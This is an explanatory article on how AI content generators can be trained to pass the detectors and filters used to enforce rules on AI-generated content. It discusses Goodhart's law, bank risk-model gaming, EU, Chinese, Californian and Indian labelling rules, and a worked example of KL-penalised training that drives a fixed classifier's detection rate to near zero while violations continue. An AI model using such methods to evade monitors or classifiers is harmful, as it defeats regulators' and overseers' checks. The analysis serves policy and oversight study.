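# Gaming of regulatory classifiers: how generators learn to pass the detectors used to enforce rules on AI-generated content

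## Classifiers, proxies and Goodhart's law

A regulatory classifier is a program that scores a piece of content so that someone can decide whether the content meets a rule. The rule may concern what the content contains, as with a ban on abusive posts, or where it came from, as with a duty to label text, images, audio or video that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced. Classifiers are useful because they can score far more items than any staff could read. But once a penalty depends on the score, developers and users of generators, the models that produce the content, have a reason to lower it. They may do so without achieving the rule's purpose, which is called gaming. Generators make gaming unusually easy because a developer can train one directly against a classifier, much as engineers train the generator in a generative adversarial network against its discriminator.

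Some people expect any enforcement that relies on classifiers to become less effective over time, while others think regulators can keep up by updating their classifiers. Other proposals would make generators mark their own output, or would disregard classifier scores and judge companies by their conduct. All of these positions depend on how a classifier's score relates to the rule it is used to enforce.

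### From content to verdict

To build a classifier, engineers collect examples that people have labelled, say ten thousand posts marked "abusive" or "acceptable". The program turns each post into a list of numbers. In the simplest designs these are word counts; in more elaborate ones a neural network computes them, and no single number has an obvious meaning. The program multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. With one common formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a total z of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until most of the labelled violations score high and most of the other posts score low.

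A score of 0.88 therefore means that, by those weights, the post is more like the examples labelled abusive than like the others. Reading the score as an 88% chance that the post breaks the rule is safe only if someone has checked that about 88% of posts with such scores do break it. The score is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one the regulator cares about.

To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold and flag everything above it. The choice trades missed violations against false alarms. The detection rate is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant items that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The table shows invented figures for 10,000 items, of which 1,000 break the rule.

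| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | Compliant items flagged (of 9,000) | False positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 60% | 45 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 80% | 180 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 95% | 900 | 10% | 49% |

The last column matters most to anyone facing an accusation, and it depends on how common violations are. If the threshold stays at 0.7 but only 100 of the 10,000 items break the rule, the classifier catches 80 violations and wrongly flags 198 compliant items. About 71% of its flags are then wrong, although neither error rate has changed.

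When researchers want a single number that does not depend on a threshold, they usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating item scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means one no better than chance. Connecting the three points in the table and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96.

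AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks violating items above compliant ones. Suppose that compliant items always score below 0.4 and violating ones score between 0.8 and 0.9. AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.7 catches every violation. If a new generator's violating items score between 0.5 and 0.6, AUROC is still 1, but the same threshold misses all of them. The regulator could lower the threshold if it knew the scores had changed. AUROC also averages detection rates over all false positive rates, including those too high to tolerate in enforcement, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and still have a poor detection rate at the strict thresholds a regulator would need.

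### Rules about content and rules about origin

A content rule concerns what an item says or shows, such as a ban on abuse or discriminatory job advertisements. An origin rule concerns where the item came from, and the standard example is a duty to mark AI output. Under both kinds of rule, a program reads an item and returns a score, but the rules differ in what the best possible classifier could do.

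If a classifier flagged every discriminatory advertisement and no others, a generator trained to pass it would write no discriminatory advertisements. Optimising against the classifier would then be a way of complying with the rule. Actual classifiers make mistakes, which leave room for gaming. Some content rules also depend on facts outside the item, such as whether an accusation is true. Still, each improvement in the classifier narrows the gap between passing and complying.

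An origin rule may have no perfect classifier, because a student and a language model can write the same sentence, letter for letter. A duty to label AI text applies only to the model's copy, but a program that reads only the text must give both copies the same score, so it must be wrong about one of them. Exact matches are rare in longer items, so detectors (classifiers that estimate whether AI made an item) can still be useful. They work to the extent that AI-made content happens to differ statistically from what people make. But nothing in AI-made content has to reveal its origin, and training a model to remove the difference does not bring its developer into compliance, because the text is still machine-made. Duties to mark output, such as the one in EU law, try to add the missing sign of origin deliberately.

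### Goodhart's law

Economists met the general problem long before anyone scored AI text. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on relationships between money and the rest of the economy that had held in past data. Those relationships then broke down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but notes that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

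Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account he meant this as a humorous aside, and he recommends a later printing of the paper, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the best source. Taken literally, the claim concerns only a correlation in past data and what happens to it when a policymaker starts to use it for control.

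Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arguably stated the idea before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples came from schools in Texarkana, where contractors were paid for pupils' gains on a test and taught the answers to items on that test. In his version, the indicator stops being informative, as in Goodhart's, and the activity it measures also gets worse. A small example would be a writer who makes prose she wrote herself rougher so that a detector will not mistake it for a machine's.

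Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the audit of British universities rather than monetary policy. Her wording is memorable partly because it omits who is optimizing the measure, how, and how hard, but these details decide the outcome for classifiers.

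### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant try to state Goodhart's law in more detail. In their basic model, a regulator has a goal G that it cannot act on directly, so it measures a proxy M and admits anything with M at or above a threshold c. (For a violation score, the scale is reversed and low scores pass.) They then distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between M and G.

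The regressional kind affects every inexact metric, because random error is enough to cause it. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting for a high M also selects for a positive error, so G will tend to be lower than M. For example, a platform that promotes only the posts with the lowest abuse scores will promote some clean posts and some abusive ones that the classifier happened to misread.

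Extremal failure occurs when a proxy is used on cases far from the ordinary ones where its relationship to the target was estimated. The estimate may have been too simple, with errors that appear only in extreme cases, or the relationship may actually be different there. For example, a detector trained on ordinary essays may give its lowest AI scores to text unlike any essay in its training set, where a low score is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

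In the causal kind, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship it relied on, even if the regulator fully understood the original one. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, where building enough of them at sites chosen with a model of wind speeds changes the wind. Likewise, a regulator might notice that posts citing a source get low abuse scores and order every post to cite one. The scores could then fall while the abuse continued.

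Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals, and it can work through any of the other mechanisms. Sometimes that party anticipates how the regulator will select and prepares for it; the paper ties this case to Campbell. In other cases, the regulator creates the problem by attaching an incentive to the metric. The paper calls these cobra effects, after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The incentive changes an agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, where M_R is the regulator's metric. The agent then looks for something that moves the metric and that the regulator had never observed or had only seen held constant. A developer fined for every flagged item may train its generator until the flags stop, without making the output any less abusive or artificial.

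A fine that depends on a score closely fits this last model, since it makes the score part of the developer's objective. The four kinds also need different fixes. Better measurement reduces regressional error, and fresh training data can widen the range of inputs on which a classifier is reliable, but neither removes a developer's incentive to look for new gaps.

Pushing a proxy higher does not always hurt the goal, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is overstated. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and study how the goal's expected value changes as the proxy rises. Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, and a is larger than b. Among items whose proxy exceeds a high value m, the expected goal then grows roughly as m × a/(a + b). If a is twice b, raising m by one point raises the expected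 goal by about two thirds of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group falls towards zero and the proxy becomes useless for ranking the top items.

In the paper's strong case, the discrepancy between proxy and goal has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. Large errors also tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Under these conditions, pushing the proxy up drives the expected value of the goal down to its minimum. The damage therefore depends on how the error is distributed and how it relates to the goal, and a regulator can usually observe neither. The paper's models also contain no malicious player, so the benign result is reassuring about honest selection with a noisy score, but not about a developer who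 deliberately exploits the error.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banking provides an unusually clean measurement of what happens when a model's output starts to cost money. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital to absorb losses. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could stay with a standard approach, in which the capital charge on a corporate loan did not depend on the bank's own estimate of risk, or it could apply to use internal models. With internal models, the charge depended on the model's estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less capital.

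Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the loan register of Germany's central bank to study the change. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose charge depended on its own estimates and others still under the standard approach. The bank reported a default probability for both, which let the researchers compare them. The estimate is for the firm, not the particular loan, so two banks that lend to the same firm in the same year should report about the same figure.

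From 2008 to 2012, the banks estimated an average default probability of 1.76% for their model-based loans, but 2.59% actually defaulted. For loans under the standard approach, the same banks overestimated defaults, reporting 2.62% when the actual rate was 2.17%. The pattern held in every year.

| Year | Model-based loans: reported | Model-based loans: actual | Standard loans: reported | Standard loans: actual |
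|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

An unexpected recession is unlikely to explain the bias, even in 2008, because the same banks' standard loans went through the same recession without it, and the gap persisted into the recovery. Comparing loans to the same firm in the same year, Behn and colleagues found that reported default probabilities were 22 to 29% lower where the estimate determined the capital charge. By their rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

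Their case for reading the gap as gaming rests mostly on where it was widest. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so shaving a little off a low estimate saves the most capital, and in the safest quarter of loans actual defaults ran at almost ten times the reported probability (0.53% against 0.06%). In the riskiest quarter the factor was 1.2. Banks with thinner capital cushions reported lower probabilities for the same firm in the same year than better-capitalised ones did. So did banks that depended more on income from lending. Interest rates pointed the same way: banks charged more on the model-based loans, about 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were no safer. (The researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.)

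None of this required anyone to tamper with an approved model. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop significantly when their loans moved to the new regime, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. The bias was larger in loans that banks granted in the year after the reform than in those from the year before. Behn and colleagues suspect that it came through the inputs, particularly unfavourable but subjective information about a borrower, which a loan officer can record or leave out. They do not allege outright fraud, and they concede that some of the gap could have arisen without intent. If the bank with the most optimistic estimate tends to win the loan, the estimates in the register will be mostly optimistic ones. Larger banks also reported somewhat higher probabilities of default for the same firm, which fits poorly with a simple account of gaming, since one might expect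 larger banks to be the best at it.

The models under the new regime were, if anything, slightly better than the others at separating firms that would default from firms that would not, which is what AUROC measures. A supervisor who checked only how the models ranked firms would have judged them good and missed that their estimates, which the capital charge depended on, were too low.

The parallel with content classifiers is limited. The banks built their own models, whereas a regulator or platform may well own the classifier and keep it from the developer. Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would have done much better, because banks would have adapted to those too, but their data include no such models, so they cannot test this. The content case is also harder because mistakes are less likely to come to light. A bad loan eventually defaults, which provides a true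 figure to compare with the reported one, but usually no later event reveals that a detector has passed a machine-written essay as human.

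## Where detectors carry legal weight in 2026

Laws on AI-generated content use detectors in two ways. Some require the provider of a generator to mark its output and supply a program that finds the mark. Others require someone, usually a platform, to judge content that may carry no mark, which means inferring its origin from the content itself.

A program that looks for a deliberate mark can be very accurate, but only a positive result is informative. If it finds nothing, the item may have been made by a person or another company's model, or somebody may have removed the mark. Forensic detection works from the item's own features, so it gives a score for unmarked content too, and anyone who wants AI output to pass as human may try to game it. A provider that is required to mark its output gets into trouble when its detector fails, so it has little to gain from training its generator to escape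 that detector, unless customers would pay for untraceable output. However, it does have a reason to choose an easy test.

### A detector as a condition of release

In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that the law require any organisation building a foundation model for public use to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output before releasing the model. Foundation models are large general-purpose generators, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Midjourney. Anyone could use the detector free of charge to check whether the model had produced all or part of an item. The prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the paper's twelve authors.

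Knott and colleagues predicted that as generators improve, the patterns that separate their output from human work will become harder to find, so a forensic detector, which has only the content to go on, will probably lose accuracy fast. Reliable detection would then need help from the generator, which only its developer can arrange. The developer might add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output. It might also keep a private log of everything the model produces and search it the way a plagiarism checker searches old essays, an option they thought people had neglected. They wanted the law to name no method, so that it would not go out of date.

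The developer would have to test the detector on human and AI content that was not used to train it, and show that it was reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods in use at the time. Knott and colleagues expected an arms race with or without a law, and did not claim that their rule would produce a perfect detector. They left the tolerable error rates to whoever interprets the law, because those rates would change with the technology. They also conceded that enforcement would be harder for open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify, and that state-sponsored groups would not comply.

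The proposal reverses the developer's incentive, because a company that cannot launch until detection works will put engineers on detection. But the company only needs a successful demonstration, which can be gamed through the choice of samples and attacks. How much this matters depends on who sets the test, which the proposal does not specify.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Providers are responsible for complying, and an authority may check whether they do, but the Act does not require a regulator to approve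 the detector before launch.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave older systems until 2 December to comply, as the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers do not have to mark output they released before August.

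No authority appears to have announced a fine or an investigation under Article 50(2) by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how strictly authorities will enforce it, because most widely used generators were on the market before August, so the duty had applied to them for only days.

The Commission's final Guidelines on Article 50 exclude source code, translations, short outputs and messages between machines from the duty, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They also exclude some business systems if the output is meant to stay inside the organisation, the environment is controlled and there are safeguards against misuse. The Commission approved the content of the Guidelines on 20 July and has since adopted them, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Guidelines are not binding, as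 William Fry points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to build

Engineers cannot work out what to build from four adjectives alone, so the Commission had six independent experts draft a voluntary code, which it published in final form on 10 June 2026. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) translates Article 50(2) into measures that a company can sign up to. Pedreschi, who worked on the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group responsible for marking and detection.

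According to the Code, no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online, so it asks for two layers. The first is metadata, information attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata is. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text needs no mark, but text above 200 tokens (word fragments, equal to roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in a long document.

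Logging, which Knott and colleagues wanted people to take more seriously, is optional under the Code and not sufficient on its own. The Code is also less neutral about methods than they had hoped the law would be. However, a provider may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

Each provider must supply a detector for every kind of mark it uses, generally for free. Access is narrower where the results are less trustworthy. The detector shows only whether that provider's system made or altered the item.

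### Error rates without a pass mark

Measure 3.2 of the Code, on reliability, requires providers to measure how accurately they detect their marks in unaltered content, and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. They must show low error rates on their own marked output and on other content, which may include output from rival systems. As far as possible, they should test on data that was not used to train or develop the system. Knott and colleagues asked for a similar test on unseen samples.

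The Code does not specify what counts as a low error rate. Its glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Taken literally, this counts false alarms but not missed marks, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. Measure 3.2 is clearly meant to cover both kinds of error, since it calls for testing on providers' own marked output, but it sets no figure for either.

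The missing figure matters more when people use several detectors together. Suppose each provider's detector gives a false match on 1% of the content that the provider's system did not make. If the errors are independent, a genuine photograph run through ten such detectors has about a 10% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^10). A provider could call either 1% or 0.01% a low rate, but at 0.01% the chance is only about 0.1%.

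Interoperability, the subject of Measure 3.4, could reduce this problem or make it worse. By 2 February 2027, providers who sign must adopt a way for their watermark detectors to work with other people's tools. One permitted option is a signpost in the content that anyone can read and that identifies which detector to use, so nobody has to try them all. Another is a shared service run by several providers, whose combined false positive rate would need to be tested separately.

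Effectiveness, in Measure 3.1, has no metric at all. It depends on whether people can get at the detector's results and understand them.

### Ordinary handling and deliberate attack

Measure 3.3 requires marks and detectors to keep working after ordinary processing such as compression, cropping and changes of file format, and after someone prints an image and scans it again. A mark that a screenshot removes would be of little use. For text, ordinary processing includes paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. That is hard to achieve for text because a paraphrase can replace most of the words that carry the mark.

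Providers also have to assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove, alter or copy a mark. They choose which attacks to consider, based on plausible real-world threats to their type of content and mark, and the Code encourages them to update that assessment often. They report the results with the same metrics as for reliability, again with no required threshold.

Bontcheva and colleagues measure resistance to malicious behaviour by whether the system can verify a mark's integrity, that is, detect tampering with it. This suits signed metadata, because an altered file no longer matches its signature, but it suits watermarks less well. If an attacker completely removes the watermark and the metadata, there is no mark left to verify, and the file looks like any other unmarked file. A provider could do well on integrity even if attackers remove many of its marks, so a regulator would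 want the detection rate after an attack reported separately.

### Who marks the homework

Commitment 4 of the Code requires providers to test their marks and detectors before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. They must document how they comply, act on shortcomings that they or outsiders substantiate, and give national authorities the documentation and access to the tools on a reasoned request. A company that builds on someone else's model may rely on that supplier's test results, but it remains responsible for complying.

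Until recognised benchmarks exist, and in particular until the AI Office (the Commission's body for AI) endorses some, the Code lets providers rely on documented internal testing, which the authorities may review. Providers may bring in independent experts, including people who try to break the marks, or test under a regulator's supervision. This outside testing is optional, because the Code uses "will" for duties and "may" for options.

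Of the arrangements in the Code, this one is closest to that of the German banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk. The provider builds the detector, selects the samples, decides which attacks are plausible and reports the error rate. No data yet show that providers skew their results as the banks seem to have done. One reason to expect less skewing is that independent researchers get free and unlimited access to the detectors, so they can run their own tests and publish a different error rate, whereas nobody outside a bank could check its estimates against its loan files.

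### Forensic detection as an optional extra

Measure 2.2 of the Code makes forensic detection optional. A provider may add a detector that looks for its own system's output after someone has stripped the marks. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that such mechanisms "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the quality requirements of Article 50(2) or of the Code. Providers who offer one may show the results only to verified experts.

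The measure includes no test results to support this judgement, so it counts as expert opinion. But the judgement concerns a comparatively easy task, because a provider looking for its own output knows the model, can generate as many examples as it likes and doesn't have to recognise output from anyone else's. A platform that wants to identify AI content from any source has none of these advantages. If forensic detection is too immature for the provider's task, it is unlikely to be ready for the platform's.

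The judgement is limited to the time of publication, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. It also covers only what a provider can rely on to meet Article 50(2), and does not stop a school, publisher or platform from using forensic detectors for its own purposes.

### What signing the Code is worth

On 8 July 2026 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 50(2), (4) and (5), and that companies may rely on it across the EU. In the opinion, the Commission also wrote, as quoted by Mondaq, that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with these obligations". The next day the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate too. An implementing act giving the Code general validity in the EU may still follow.

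Signing and following the Code therefore gives a company a strong argument that it complies, but not immunity. The Commission intends to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and authorities may count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine, according to Reed Smith. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says such companies should expect more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with the Code's.

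The caveat in the opinion is useful against gaming because an authority can check more than a provider's documents. A provider whose marks disappear in ordinary use therefore cannot be sure that good paperwork will protect it. However, authorities may lack the staff or skill to make these checks.

The European Commission's list shows that 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and detection by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the tools already exist. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) points to the company's SynthID watermark. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a research demo that helps people check whether Meta's AI made an image. Both companies describe tools for tracing known systems, and neither offers a general test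 for AI content.

### China, California and India

Other governments give platforms more of the work. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require platforms to first check a file's metadata for the hidden label that Chinese generators must add. If the label is there, the platform must tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader declares AI involvement, the notice must say that the item may be AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it must mark the item as suspected AI content.

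That last step gives forensic detection a legal role, because "other traces" can include features that nobody added as a mark. The Measures set no error rate for this detection. They vary the wording of the notice with the strength of the evidence, which limits the harm from a mistake, but a "suspected" notice on a real picture may still harm the photographer.

California's AI Transparency Act relies on providers' own marks. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered an image, video or audio file. It does not cover text. An October 2025 amendment set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to look for standard provenance data, which records a file's origin, and show it to users.

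India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules require large social media platforms to ask uploaders whether realistic audio or visual content is synthetic, and to verify the answer using "appropriate technical measures", which can include automated tools. An uploader who wants to hide a video's origin will answer no and remove any marks that identify it as synthetic, so the platform may have only a forensic detector to check the answer.

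| Rule | Who runs the detector | On what content | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | The provider supplies it; the public and authorities use it | Output of the provider's own system: text, images, audio, video | A user learns the origin; a provider that fails in its duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, labelling measures | The platform | Uploaded content, marked or unmarked | A notice that the item is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated; authorities can penalise a platform that neglects its duties |
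| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider supplies it; the public uses it | Images, video and audio from the provider's own system | A user learns the origin; a provider in breach faces $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| California, platform duty from 2027 | The large platform | Files that carry standard provenance data | The platform shows the data to users |
| India, 2026 amendment | The large social media platform | Realistic audio and visual uploads, marked or unmarked | A label on the item; a platform that knowingly fails to act can lose its protection from liability for users' posts |

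None of these rules contains a pure regulatory classifier for origin, meaning a program whose score on unmarked content is enough to prove that someone broke the law. The EU and California rely on marks. China and India let a forensic score influence how a platform treats an item, but the state holds the platform responsible for its overall diligence. The 2023 proposal would have gone further by letting a developer use a forensic detector to comply, if the detector proved reliable enough.

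Even so, the Chinese and Indian rules already create an incentive to game such a score. An uploader who expects a "suspected" label to reduce a video's audience has a reason to look for a version that the platform's detector won't flag. The platform's interest is less clear. It wants to avoid trouble with the regulator, but it also loses something each time it labels a popular video, and neither country's rules set a minimum detection rate.

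### Content rules and the filters behind them

The EU has also added a content rule in which classifiers have a supporting role. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry explains that the ban covers a general-purpose tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

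Under this rule, a provider can use the score from its output filter, which is a classifier, as part of its defence, but a passing score does not prove that the provider complied. If users could still reliably obtain the forbidden images from a generator that passed its own filter, the safeguard would not meet the law's standard.

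## How a generator learns to pass a fixed classifier

Every classifier misses some violations, and in theory this allows enforcement to decay. If flagged items cost a developer money, the developer will train its generator to produce items that pass. Some of those items comply with the rule, and others are violations that the classifier misses. As long as the classifier stays the same, further training can shift more of the output towards these missed violations. The flag rate falls whether the generator complies more or evades detection more, so the regulator can no longer use it to judge how much of the output breaks the rule. How far the output shifts towards missed violations depends on what else the developer rewards and how hard it trains the generator.

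### Two networks trained against each other

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gives machine learning's standard account of a generator trained against a classifier. It proposed training two neural networks together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an item, such as an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an item x came from the real training data rather than from G. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

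Both networks train on the same quantity, which D tries to maximise and G to minimise:

average of log D(x) over real items + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated items

D raises the total by giving real items probabilities near 1 and generated items probabilities near 0. G affects only the second average, which it lowers by producing items that D rates as probably real.

To find the best possible discriminator, hold G fixed and consider a single item x. It occurs with probability p_data in the real data and p_gen in the generator's output, so it contributes p_data × log D + p_gen × log(1 − D) to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data/D = p_gen/(1 − D), and therefore

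D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The best discriminator gives 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. If G reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two probabilities are equal for every item, so the best discriminator returns 0.5 for everything and does no better than a coin toss. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this exact match is the only optimum for G, and that training reaches it if the networks have unlimited capacity and D finds its best response at every step, though real networks meet neither condition.

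In practice, D trains for one or more steps, then G trains for one, and the cycle repeats. G's update uses the gradient of D's output, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in the item. This gradient can be weak early in training, when D rejects everything G produces with near certainty and small changes hardly move the score. The paper therefore changes G's objective to get a stronger gradient.

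### When the discriminator belongs to a regulator

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator is retrained soon after the generator finds a weakness, which removes the weakness. The generator can make lasting improvements only by resembling the real data more closely. A regulator's classifier may stay the same for months, so a developer can keep using any weakness that training finds. An output of one half from a freshly trained discriminator is therefore evidence that the generator matches the real data, but a low violation score from an old classifier does not show that an item complies with the rules, because the generator may have learned to exploit a weakness in the classifier.

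If the developer can see only verdicts, it has no gradient from the classifier to follow, but it can still use reinforcement learning. The generator produces samples, each sample receives a reward, and training makes samples with higher rewards more likely. This takes more attempts than following a gradient, particularly if almost every sample fails at first.

Reinforcement learning is the natural choice for text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount to see how the detector's score moves. In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) took adversarial networks as their model of the arms race over detection, but noted that text versions had not improved on ordinary training. They instead tuned a small language model on a detector's output. Once a weakness is known, a generator can exploit it for every user. This is one reason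 Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, expected detection to remain "always a step behind".

The other difference is that a developer needs a generator that people will pay for, not only one that passes the classifier. A chatbot that answered every question with the same harmless paragraph would pass any abuse filter, but nobody would buy it. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator can collapse onto a few outputs if it trains for too long without an update to the discriminator. Language models have the same problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model that maximises reward alone will put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect.

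### Reward with a penalty for drift

Engineers usually prevent this collapse by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let p0(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, p(x) the new model's probability, and r(x) the reward. The developer maximises

sum of p(x) × r(x) − b × sum of p(x) × log(p(x)/p0(x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models, which is zero if they are identical and grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. The weight b sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, so a smaller b means stronger optimisation for reward.

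*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero:

r(x) − b × (log(p(x)/p0(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since b and λ are the same for every output, log p(x) equals log p0(x) + r(x)/b plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

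p(x) is proportional to p0(x) × exp(r(x)/b)

The new model's probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by exp(r/b) and then rescaled to sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers later largely rediscovered.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a shorter proof, which rewrites the objective as its best attainable value minus b times the model's KL divergence from this solution. The developer therefore gains from any step that reduces this divergence, even if training never reaches the solution. Training may well stop short because, as Korbak and colleagues note, a given network may be unable to represent the solution.

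### A worked example

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are violations that the classifier flags, 8% are compliant and 2% are violations that the classifier misses. The classifier never flags compliant outputs. Each unflagged output earns a reward of 1, and each violation, flagged or not, earns an extra 0.2 because users want violating content. So flagged violations earn 0.2, compliant outputs earn 1 and missed violations earn 1.2.

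At b = 0.2 the multipliers are e^1, e^5 and e^6, or about 2.7, 148 and 403. Multiplying them by the original shares gives 2.45, 11.87 and 8.07, which add up to 22.39. Dividing each product by that total gives the shares in the third row of the table.

| Drift penalty b | Flagged violations | Compliant items | Missed violations | All violations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 8% | 2% | 92% | 98% |
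| 0.5 | 62.3% | 27.4% | 10.2% | 72.6% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 10.9% | 53.0% | 36.0% | 47.0% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 35.1% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 93.2% | almost 0% |

The classifier's detection rate drops from 98% to 0.2% by the time b reaches 0.1, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. A regulator who watched only the flags would see the share of flagged items fall from nine in ten to about one in 750, although nearly two thirds of the output would still break the rule.

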